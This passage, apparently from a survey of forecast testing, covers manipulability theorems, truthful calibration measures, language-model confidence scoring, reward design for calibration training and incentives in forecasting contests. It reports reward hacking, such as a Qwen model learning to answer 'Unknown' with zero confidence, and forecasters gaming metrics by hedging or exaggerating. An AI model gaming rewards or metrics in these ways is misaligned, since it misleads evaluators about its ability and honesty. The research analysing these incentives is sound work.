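At level 1, the near misses for all the listed sequences together have a probability of at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. At level 2 the bound is 1/4, and it halves with each further level. The theory fails if the weather is a near miss at every level. If the theory is true, the probability of that is below all these bounds, so it is zero.

By contrast, an uninformed forecaster who picks a theory at random is certain to fail on some weather. For each listed sequence, some day is late enough to work for almost all the theories the forecaster might pick. Weather that follows one listed sequence past that day, then departs from it, and does the same at every level of strictness will be a near miss for nearly all those theories at once. The tester needs the complete theory to run this test, because the right days depend on what the theory predicts along listed sequences that the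 weather may never follow.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. The sequences on which the forecaster fails form a large set in a topological sense, so whatever the weather has been so far, it could still continue into that set. But a set can be large in this sense and still have probability zero. Olszewski and Sandroni prove in *Strategic Manipulation* that no test that passes the truth can avoid this weakness. For any such test and any probability distribution over weather sequences, such as the tester's own opinion about the climate, an uninformed forecaster can randomise so that the distribution gives probability close to one to sequences on which the forecaster is likely to pass.

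Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that the forecaster can delay failure past any date chosen in advance. A test that looks only at the first m days is a finite test, and the minimax argument works for finite tests even when the tester has the complete theory. A forecaster who plans to retire in 40 years can therefore keep a false reputation until then. They don't confidently recommend their own test, and they point out that a theory can pass it without being close to the truth.

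### Ruling out some truths

The theorem's proof depends on the forecaster being free to report a mixture of processes as though it were the true process. The proof fails if the tester knows enough to rule out the mixture.

Suppose the tester in the 100-day example knows that the chance of rain is never between 30% and 70%. An informed forecaster is then right with probability at least 70% each day, so it reaches a pass mark of 60 days about 99% of the time. To see how an uninformed forecaster does, suppose that 100 coin tosses determine the whole weather sequence in advance. Each possible sequence is an allowed process, since the chance of rain on every day is either 0 or 100%. But a forecaster who doesn't know the sequence is right with probability one half each day, whatever its strategy, and reaches 60 less than 3% of the time. Since that is an average over all the sequences, every strategy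 must pass less than 3% of the time on at least one of them. The mixture of all these processes is a fair coin, which the tester has ruled out, so the test doesn't have to pass a forecaster who reports it.

Olszewski and Sandroni prove a version of this that excludes much less. They rule out only theories whose forecasts have too small an average squared distance from 50%. To pass, a forecaster's theory must make the actual weather at least K times as probable as a fair coin does, where the tester sets K. Given enough days, an informed forecaster almost certainly passes, and no strategy can assure an uninformed one of passing.

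Pomatto works out exactly which restrictions are enough. The distance between two processes is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event, so a distance of 1 means some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. A non-manipulable test that reaches a verdict in finite time exists if and only if some mixture of the allowed truths (or of their limits) is at a distance close to 1 from every allowed truth. The tester can then use that mixture as a benchmark. It is what a Bayesian who knew only which truths were possible would forecast, and a real forecaster passes if it gave the actual weather a higher probability than the mixture did.

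One class that meets the condition is the Markov processes, in which the chance of rain depends only on whether it rained the day before. A Bayesian who doesn't know these chances keeps revising its estimates, so its forecasts depend on the entire record and no Markov process matches them. A class doesn't meet the condition if it only requires the chance of rain on the first day to be below 25% or above 75% and allows anything afterwards. Pomatto also shows that comparisons with a Bayesian benchmark are the best tests of this kind. For a given amount of data and a given chance of passing an informed forecaster, no other test gives an uninformed one a lower guaranteed chance of passing.

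Ruling out some truths doesn't help if every mixture of the remaining truths, and every limit of them, is also allowed. An important example is exchangeable processes, in which a sequence's probability doesn't depend on the order of its wet and dry days. Bruno de Finetti proved that each of these is equivalent to repeatedly tossing a coin whose bias was drawn at random beforehand. An informed forecaster knows the distribution from which the bias was drawn. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, point out that an uninformed forecaster can still manipulate any test here that ends after a finite number of days.

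With an infinite record, however, they show that a non-manipulable test is possible. The tester can work out the bias exactly from the long-run frequency of rain, and can work out exactly which distribution the forecaster started from by looking at how its daily forecasts changed as the results came in. A version of the 2009 construction then tests whether that bias could plausibly have come from that distribution, and it can't be manipulated. With a finite record, the tester can estimate the bias as precisely as they like, but no non-manipulable test is possible.

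In 2010, Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein proposed a different test for processes whose long-run patterns a forecaster can learn from experience. The forecaster must name a deadline by which it can make sharp predictions about future frequencies. An informed forecaster knows when it will be ready, and the tester can check whether an uninformed one meets the deadline it named.

All these tests may reject a competent forecaster out of hand if the truth lies outside the class that the tester had in mind. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, argues that a tester should be willing to run some risk of this kind. To insist on passing every conceivable truth, including ones to which the tester gives no credence at all, makes sense only for someone extremely averse to uncertainty. Stewart's tester instead has prior beliefs about which process is true and makes daily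 forecasts from them. The forecaster must meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, it gives the actual weather a higher probability than the tester's forecasts do.
2. Its forecasts keep differing from the tester's, so that the sum of the squared differences grows without limit.

The second condition is meant to prevent copying. Suppose the tester says 50% on the first day, the forecaster says 60%, and it rains. The forecaster is ahead by a factor of 1.2, and it can keep that lead forever by repeating the tester's forecasts. If copying isn't allowed, an uninformed forecaster must keep disagreeing with the tester, and by the tester's own beliefs it is certain to fall behind. An informed forecaster passes unless the tester's forecasts approach the true probabilities so fast that the sum of squared differences stays finite. In that case Stewart's test fails the informed forecaster, but the tester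 has little need for one because its own forecasts are already accurate.

### Making the test hard to compute

The minimax theorem guarantees that the uninformed forecaster has a winning strategy, but it doesn't limit how long that strategy takes to compute. For any limit on a forecaster's computing time, *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test that needs only moderately more time and that no uninformed forecaster within the limit can pass. The tester runs the forecasting algorithms in advance and, much like Dawid's adversary, constructs a weather sequence in which each algorithm repeatedly gives the actual outcome a probability of at most one half. If that sequence occurs, the tester fails any forecaster that gave it a probability below ε.

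A second test is easy to run but seems very hard to cheat. The tester reads the record of wet and dry days as a string of zeros and ones and checks whether it encodes a number followed by its prime factors, such as 15, 5, 3. If it does, the tester looks up the probability that the forecaster gave to those factors after seeing the number. The forecaster fails if this probability is less than ε and passes otherwise.

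An informed forecaster fails only if something happens to which it correctly gave a probability below ε, so it passes with probability at least 1 − ε. An uninformed forecaster must pass whatever the weather, including weather that encodes a large number and its factors, so it must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone with access to its forecasts could then factor the number in about 1/ε attempts by drawing candidate factors at random from those forecasts. A fast uninformed forecaster that passed this test would therefore provide a fast method for factoring, which Fortnow and Vohra considered unlikely to exist. They strengthen the result with another test, which an uninformed forecaster can pass only if it can solve a class of problems thought to be even harder.

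Weather that encodes factorisations is unusual. *Can theories be tested?*, a later paper that treats forecast testing as a problem in cryptography, contains a theorem that limits what this approach can achieve when nature is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Under the theorem, for any polynomial-time test that passes informed forecasters, some uninformed polynomial-time forecaster also passes with high probability.

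### Testing forecasters against each other

The single-record problem disappears if the tester can compare two forecasters on the same days, because an unpredictable climate is then equally hard for both. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative testing of experts* shows that if one of two forecasters is informed, a simple test can identify the informed one within a fixed number of days. The test doesn't require complete theories from the forecasters or assumptions about the weather. It multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened and favours the one with the larger product, which is equivalent to comparing their total logarithmic scores.

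The reason that strategy doesn't help the uninformed forecaster is a short calculation. Let the true chance of rain on some day be p, which the informed forecaster reports, and let the other forecaster say q. The ratio of the uninformed forecaster's product to the informed one's is then multiplied by q/p if it rains and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. On average it is multiplied by

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

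The ratio starts at 1, and no choice of q can make it grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Every real disagreement tends to push the ratio down. If the true chance of rain is always 70% and the uninformed forecaster always says 50%, after 50 days the informed forecaster's product will typically be about 60 times the uninformed forecaster's.

An uninformed forecaster can avoid losing to an informed one only by making similar forecasts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test is guaranteed to pick the informed forecaster unless the uninformed one's forecasts were close to the truth on all but a limited number of days.

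Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, arrive at nearly the same test by asking what properties a comparison should have. After each day, their test gives the first forecaster a rank between 0 and 1 and gives the second the remainder. First, the rank should depend on the forecasts and not on who made them. Second, if one forecaster gives an event a much higher probability than the other does, that forecaster should have some chance of ranking higher when the event happens. Third, neither forecaster should have reason to expect a verdict against itself. For example, any set of outcomes that leaves a forecaster with a rank below 0.1 in the long run must be at most one ninth as probable by its own forecasts as by its rival's.

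Essentially only one test meets all three requirements. For each forecaster, it multiplies together the probabilities the forecaster gave to what happened, then divides that product by the sum of both forecasters' products to get a rank. The rank only compares the two forecasters, so a forecaster can rank high and still be wrong. Suppose each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but after ten days, five of them wet, the first has a rank of 0.993.

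Even with two forecasters, a tester sometimes cannot tell which one is informed. If they disagree about the first day and agree on every later day, only the first day's outcome can help the tester choose between them. In an earlier paper, *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), Kavaler and Smorodinsky let the tester see the entire infinite sequence of outcomes before choosing one forecaster or declaring the matter undecided. They prove that a tester who never chooses the wrong forecaster must sometimes remain undecided. A test can always rank the informed forecaster higher only if, for any two probability distributions that could be the true one, some event is certain under one and impossible under the other.

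Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, adapt calibration to the same purpose. Their cross-calibration test groups days by the combination of forecasts made. On days when one forecaster said 40% and another said 30%, the frequency of rain can't match both, so at least one of them will fail if there are enough such days. An informed forecaster passes with probability one, no matter what the others do. If one of the forecasters is informed, an uninformed one is certain to fail under all but a topologically small set of truths. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, this one has no fixed limit on how long it takes.

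When no forecaster is informed, a test that only compares forecasters will still favour one of them. Cross-calibration can in principle fail everyone, but an uninformed forecaster who knows the others' strategies can pass it, because the others' forecasts then become part of the test. *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) extends the manipulation results to tests that compare forecasters.

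Feinberg and Stewart recover some protection by making their test slightly stricter, although it then fails some informed forecasters. Two uninformed forecasters who randomise independently have no chance of both passing the stricter test, except on a topologically small set of weather sequences. But if they can coordinate, they can make the same random choices and pass together, just as a single forecaster could.

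Comparative tests also require the forecasters to announce their forecasts at the same time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's uninformed forecaster loses because it can't predict the informed one's forecast. If it saw that forecast before giving its own, it could copy it every day, and the two products would always be equal.

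## Calibration scores that reward hiding what one knows

Most published evaluations report a calibration error, usually the ECE, rather than a pass or fail, and treat a lower error as better. An uninformed forecaster can keep this error low through forecast hedging, and an informed one can often lower its error by withholding what it knows.

### Why a vaguer forecast gets a lower error

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with many unrelated events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An informed forecaster knows each probability and reports it. No two forecasts are the same, so each forms its own group, and the frequency in that group is either 0 or 1. Every forecast is therefore at least 1/3 away from the frequency it is compared with, so the ECE is at least 1/3 and averages 0.48.

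A forecaster who says 50% for every event has only one group, so their ECE is the gap between 50% and the overall frequency. This gap averages 0.04 for 100 events and approaches zero as the number of events grows. A forecaster who always says 51% is slightly miscalibrated, but their expected ECE for 100 events is also about 0.04.

Binning the forecasts reduces the penalty for honesty but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, point out that with n forecasts spread over m bins, the honest forecaster's error from chance alone is around √(m/n), while a constant forecaster's is around √(1/n). With 1,000 events and bins ten percentage points wide, the honest forecasts in this example occupy four bins and have an expected ECE of about 0.025, compared with 0.013 for always forecasting 50%.

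This happens because forecasts that are too high cancel those that are too low within a group, but not between groups, so merging all the groups into one allows the most cancellation. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts can't raise a forecaster's error under the ECE or any of the other calibration measures then in use. This holds for every possible set of outcomes, not just on average. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the honest forecaster, whose expected score is 0.241, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecaster.

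### Truthful calibration measures

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, defined this problem formally. Suppose the forecaster knows the true probability of each event, given everything that has happened so far. A calibration measure is truthful if reporting those probabilities minimises the forecaster's expected error. It is approximately truthful, or (α, β)-truthful, if the honest forecaster's expected error is at most α times the lowest any strategy can achieve, plus β.

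A measure that gives everyone zero is truthful, so a useful measure must meet two more conditions. A measure is complete if the average error of a calibrated forecaster shrinks to zero as the events accumulate, and sound if the average error of a miscalibrated one doesn't. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because someone who correctly says 50% for every toss of a fair coin always scores 0.25.

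Haghtalab and colleagues show how an informed forecaster can exploit the usual measures when it sees each outcome before making its next forecast. Suppose the weather comes in blocks of three days. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. The honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the frequency of rain on the 50% days differs from 50% by about four percentage points on average, purely by chance. This error occurs on a third of the days, so the forecaster's ECE averages 0.013.

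A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, the forecaster says 50% again on the second day, which it knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, it instead says 50% again on the third day, which it knows will be wet. Each block then has two 50% forecasts, one followed by rain and one not, so the ECE is exactly zero. But the Brier score worsens, doubling from 0.083 to 0.167.

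The table gives the largest gaps that Haghtalab and colleagues report for the common measures. The errors are totals over T days, on the sequences where each measure does worst.

| Measure | Best strategic forecaster | Honest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | grows like T |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | grows like √T |
| Distance from calibration | 0 | grows like √T |
| U-calibration | stays bounded | grows like √T |

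Distance from calibration is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Under this measure, a strategic forecaster can score better than an honest one even without a contrived setup like the three-day blocks. Mingda Qiao and a co-author had already found that when every day is an independent toss of the same coin, the honest forecaster's distance grows like √T, while another strategy keeps it to a power of log T. Haghtalab and colleagues extend this result to smooth calibration error and to any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

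The proposed remedy is to compute the smooth calibration error on a random half of the days and average it over all possible samples. In the block example, the strategic forecaster can no longer count on its second 50% forecast to offset the first, because a sample may include one day without the other. Under this measure, honest forecasting is optimal up to a constant factor.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees outcomes as it goes, even if the events are independent. The simplest argument in the paper concerns a measure that ignores the order of the days. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether it rains on each of the first ten days, rain is certain on the next ten, and the first ten all turn out dry. An honest forecaster will have said 50% on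 ten dry days, and so looks badly miscalibrated. If it keeps saying 50% on the next ten days, even though it knows rain is certain, it will have rain on half of its 50% days and look perfectly calibrated.

This opportunity arises only once in 1,024 times, so the result matters less in practice than it might seem. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

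A more serious conflict arises if the measure is also meant to protect people who act on the forecasts. U-calibration, which is designed for this, measures the most that any decision-maker could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that U-calibration encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty. They also prove that every complete measure that limits this loss is far from truthful on some sequences, where the honest forecaster's total error grows like T and a strategic one's only like √T. The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise affects each day's true probability, and for that case they construct a measure that limits the loss and is nearly truthful.

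### The averaged two-bin error

If the forecaster must submit all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes, and the events are independent, a calibration measure can be exactly truthful. Hartline and colleagues' measure takes T forecasts r<sub>t</sub> and outcomes y<sub>t</sub>, and works as follows:

1. Pick a boundary q at random between 0 and 1. Put the forecasts below q in one bin and the rest in the other.
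2. In each bin, add up the differences r<sub>t</sub> − y<sub>t</sub> and square the sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

If a forecaster honestly reports the true probabilities of two independent events, 20% and 80%, and neither happens, the forecasts differ from the outcomes by 0.2 and 0.8. With probability 0.4, the boundary is at or below 20% or above 80%, so both forecasts are in the same bin and the squared sum is 1² = 1. With probability 0.6, the boundary separates them, and the two squares add up to 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.808, and dividing by 2² gives an error of 0.202.

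The error is also 0.202 if both events happen, 0.012 if only the second does, and 0.192 if only the first does. The expected error is 0.08.

To see why no other report can do better, consider any one bin, and let p<sub>t</sub> be the true probabilities. The expected square of a random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, and the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. The expected squared sum in the bin is therefore

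(Σ(r<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>))² + Σp<sub>t</sub>(1 − p<sub>t</sub>).

Now add the bins together. Every event is in exactly one bin, so the second part always comes to the same total, however the forecaster's reports affect the binning. After dividing by T² and averaging over the boundaries,

expected error = (the error with p<sub>t</sub> in place of y<sub>t</sub>) + (1/T²) Σp<sub>t</sub>(1 − p<sub>t</sub>).

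The first term is zero for an honest forecaster and can't be negative for anyone. The second doesn't depend on the reports.

The usual squared version of binned ECE divides each bin's squared sum by the number of forecasts in the bin before adding the bins together. Chance then contributes about the same amount for every bin, whatever its size, so a forecaster can reduce the total by using fewer bins. The new measure is truthful because it leaves out that division. The same change works with many bins, as long as the outcomes don't influence how the tester draws the bins.

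The table compares four ways of reporting on the same two events.

| Report on the two events | Expected ECE | Expected two-bin error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% (honest) | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Honest forecasting has the worst ECE of the four. The two-bin error removes this reward for hiding knowledge, but it doesn't reward having knowledge, because it gives the same 0.08 to a forecaster who can tell the two events apart and to one who can't.

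In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the informed forecaster has a slight advantage. Lu and colleagues show that when the events are themselves a random sample, a calibrated forecaster's expected error under measures of this kind is its expected Brier score divided by the number of events. For 1,000 events, this gives 0.000241 for the informed forecaster and 0.00025 for the one who always says 50%. Chance typically moves the gap by about ten times its expected size, so the measure can't detect the difference in practice. Their Brier scores differ by 0.009, about three times the standard error of that difference.

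Truthful measures make rankings more stable. Lu and colleagues trained image classifiers on a standard set of photographs and compared many versions saved at different points in training. Under the usual measure, changing the number of bins could reverse the ranking, so that more accurate classifiers appeared worse calibrated. Under the truthful measures, more accurate classifiers had lower errors whatever the number of bins.

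### Language models' stated confidence

Researchers often ask a language model to answer questions and state the probability that each answer is right, then score these probabilities with the ECE. A model can look well calibrated by always stating its average accuracy, just as a rain forecaster can by always stating the average frequency of rain.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first reports 60% confidence on every question, so its ECE is zero. The second reports 80% confidence on the 50 easier questions and gets 45 (90%) right, then reports 40% on the 50 harder ones and gets 15 (30%) right. Its ECE is 0.10, but it is more useful for deciding which answers to check. It also has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.24.

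Many papers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the first model and 0.81 for the second. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies confidence before and after reasoning, for this reason reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

Some real models state nearly constant confidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, from the probabilities it gave to its own words. On one dataset, all 2,000 of its answers had a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 99.9%, but only 55.6% were correct, for an ECE of 0.443. On an easier dataset, its confidence was again always above 90%, but the ECE was only 0.087 because 91.1% of its answers were correct.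 Its confidence was no more informative there. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise warns that the ECE can fall during training simply because the model gets more answers right.

Models' stated confidence has usually been too high and too uniform. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it averaged 88% across the paper's question sets and changed too little between easy and hard tasks. More accurate models aren't always better calibrated. On a proof benchmark in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an expected calibration error of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated than Gemini 3 but only 41% accurate.

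### Training models on proper scores

Training the model on a proper score may not fix this, because a language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, while a weather forecaster can't choose the event being forecast. Suppose the reward is only the negative of the Brier score. A model whose best answer is 60% likely to be right has an expected reward of −0.24 if it gives that answer with 60% confidence. It can get the maximum reward, zero, by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

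Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a point for a correct answer. With z equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and a stated confidence of q, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

If the answer is correct with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging the reward over all the confidence thresholds that different users might require before accepting an answer.

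The logarithmic score can't simply replace the Brier term, because it penalises honest uncertainty too heavily. A model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that, under rewards that allowed this behaviour, a small Qwen model was sometimes answering "Unknown" with confidence 0 by the end of training. With a scaled-down logarithmic reward, the model didn't do this, and its accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only to be correct.

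Truthful calibration measures need a similar repair. Lu and colleagues show that a measure that is truthful for yes/no events is not truthful when applied to a classifier's confidence in its top answer, because the classifier can change which event the tester scores. Adding a small penalty for wrong answers restores truthfulness.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The last row of the table, calculated for comparison, shows what the model trained only for correctness would have scored if it had stated 63% every time.

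| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Trained only for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Trained with the combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Trained only for correctness, always stating 63% | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 |

The headline result is a fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but a constant confidence would have scored even lower. Most of the improvement in the Brier score comes from lowering confidence overall, which a constant could also do. The rise in AUROC to 0.69 and the last 0.02 or so of the Brier improvement are the evidence that the model learned to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. On six other datasets, the combined reward gave an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the untrained model. Asking the correctness-only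 model to reason about its uncertainty before answering hardly helped, and its ECE on the original task was still 0.34.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used the combined reward to train a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC didn't rise. The model mostly shifted between a few confidence values that it used often, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two test sets, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

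They attribute this to the model learning only from the confidence values it tries. Before training, it stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its answers, so it had little chance to learn that low confidence brings a higher reward on hard problems. They therefore added a preparatory stage in which the model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of the 50 that were correct and that answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if not). The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value, learning to state confidence from all the answers but learning to reason only from the correct ones.

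For models trained with the combined reward, this preparation lowered the average ECE on eight mathematics benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. The untrained model's AUROC was 0.72, so training made the model better at sorting right answers from wrong ones even without the preparation. The preparation also improved both measures, on average, with each of the four other training methods that Wang and colleagues tried. On eight general reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics, the preparatory stage on its own cut the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, so the model became much better calibrated by the usual measure. But the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, which means the model's confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

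## Contests and question choices that break honest scoring

Proper scoring rules no longer encourage honesty when a contest rewards only the top few scores, because a forecaster can improve its chance of winning by reporting something other than its belief.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and a prize goes to whoever has the better Brier score on that one question. If both report 60%, they tie and toss a coin for the prize. If one of them reports 100% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, but the prize depends only on whose score is better.

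A forecaster who reported 61% would win just as often, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the rival can reason the same way and report 62%, and neither has a reason to stop until both report 100%. The organiser then receives two forecasts of 100% for an event that both forecasters think has a 60% chance.

The person with the best forecast may even be certain to lose. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win unless she moves to an extreme. This exaggeration is the opposite of herding, in which forecasters stay too close to the consensus.

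Contestants do behave this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on the data science site Kaggle. He modeled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Contestants who can see the standings may also adjust their forecasts to suit their position. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York, where some players gambled as the end approached. MacKay, who was leading the 2010 tournament with a few games to go, instead switched to more cautious forecasts to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the player in second place had been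 submitting all along.

MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance. This stops players from reacting to the standings but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, since the two forecasters in the 60% example also report before knowing anything about the result. Paying every forecaster in proportion to its score would remove that incentive. But many organisers prefer a single large prize because it attracts more attention and is simpler to pay.

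### Committing to one version of the future

A forecaster that exaggerates on many independent questions will usually be found out, but this is less likely when the questions are correlated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a system in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster works out the probability of each event under either winner and averages the two. A forecaster that wants to top the leaderboard can pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

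Paleka and colleagues work through a simplified version with biased coins, which can be restated as an election with two equally likely winners. Suppose there are 100 questions. Each has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes" if candidate A wins and a one-third chance if candidate B wins, and the questions are otherwise independent. The table shows each forecaster's expected Brier score and chance of finishing first among the three.

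| Forecast on every question | Score if A wins | Score if B wins | Expected score | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (bets on A) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 | 48% |
| 33% (bets on B) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 | 48% |
| 50% (honest) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 4% |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but almost never wins. With more questions of the same kind, the honest forecaster wins even less often, because chance is less likely to keep the gambler who picked the right candidate from scoring highest.

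Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted trying to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". They say it is unclear whether language models do anything similar, since the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. Even if no model does this deliberately, when a benchmark compares many models with different biases, the one whose bias happens to match events will probably come top, and its score will overstate its ability.

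The proposed remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, changing the forecast date each time so that the 2024 election is uncertain in only one period. With ten such periods and many questions in each, a forecaster that bets on one side every time must guess right in at least eight to beat the honest one on average, and the chance of that is about 5%.

### Luck among many entrants

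Even if everyone is honest and the questions are independent, the winner of a large contest may just be lucky. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers 100 questions that all have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and has an average Brier score of exactly 0.25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has a slightly worse expected score of 0.26, but has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 20 of these guessers in a contest, there is about a 95% chance that at least one does.

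Aldous also simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. They gave nearly identical forecasts and so got nearly identical scores. Contestants with errors of about ten points gave more varied forecasts, and a few of them happened to err toward the actual outcomes on most questions.

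The effect weakens if nobody is close to the truth. When the errors ranged from 15 to 45 points instead, the more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though still less reliably than one might expect. The simulation also assumes that contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so there are fewer distinct sets of forecasts and fewer chances for one of them to win by luck.

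Adding questions makes a worse forecaster less likely to win by luck. MacKay calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are always ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by ten points, their average scores over 100 questions have to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. MacKay won the 2010 York tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

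### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize but award it by lottery, with odds that depend on the forecasters' scores. Let S<sub>i</sub> be 1 minus forecaster i's Brier score on an event, so that higher is better. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (S<sub>i</sub> − the average S of the other forecasters).

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with their score relative to the others' scores. The chances can't be negative because the scores lie between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1 because the adjustments cancel out.

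Honesty is optimal because a forecaster can influence only its own S<sub>i</sub>, and its chance of winning rises linearly with that score. It therefore maximises its chance of winning by maximising its expected Brier-based score, which it does by reporting its belief. In the 60% example, a forecaster who reports 100% against an honest rival now has an expected S of 0.60 against the rival's 0.76, so its chance of winning falls from 50% to 42%.

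Subtracting the others' average is essential. If the organiser instead divided each score by the total, the divisor would depend on the outcome, and a forecaster could exploit that, as with a skill score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% and faces a rival who says 100% would have a 71% chance of winning by reporting 50% and a 74% chance by reporting 80%.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative, so some randomness is also unavoidable. A fixed number of yes/no events has finitely many possible outcomes, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports. Some pairs of different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of them loses nothing by submitting the other.

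The lottery often picks the wrong person. Even if one forecaster is perfect and all the others are as wrong as possible, the perfect one's chance of winning is only 2/n, or 2% in a field of 100. Using many events doesn't help if the organiser picks one at random and runs the lottery on that.

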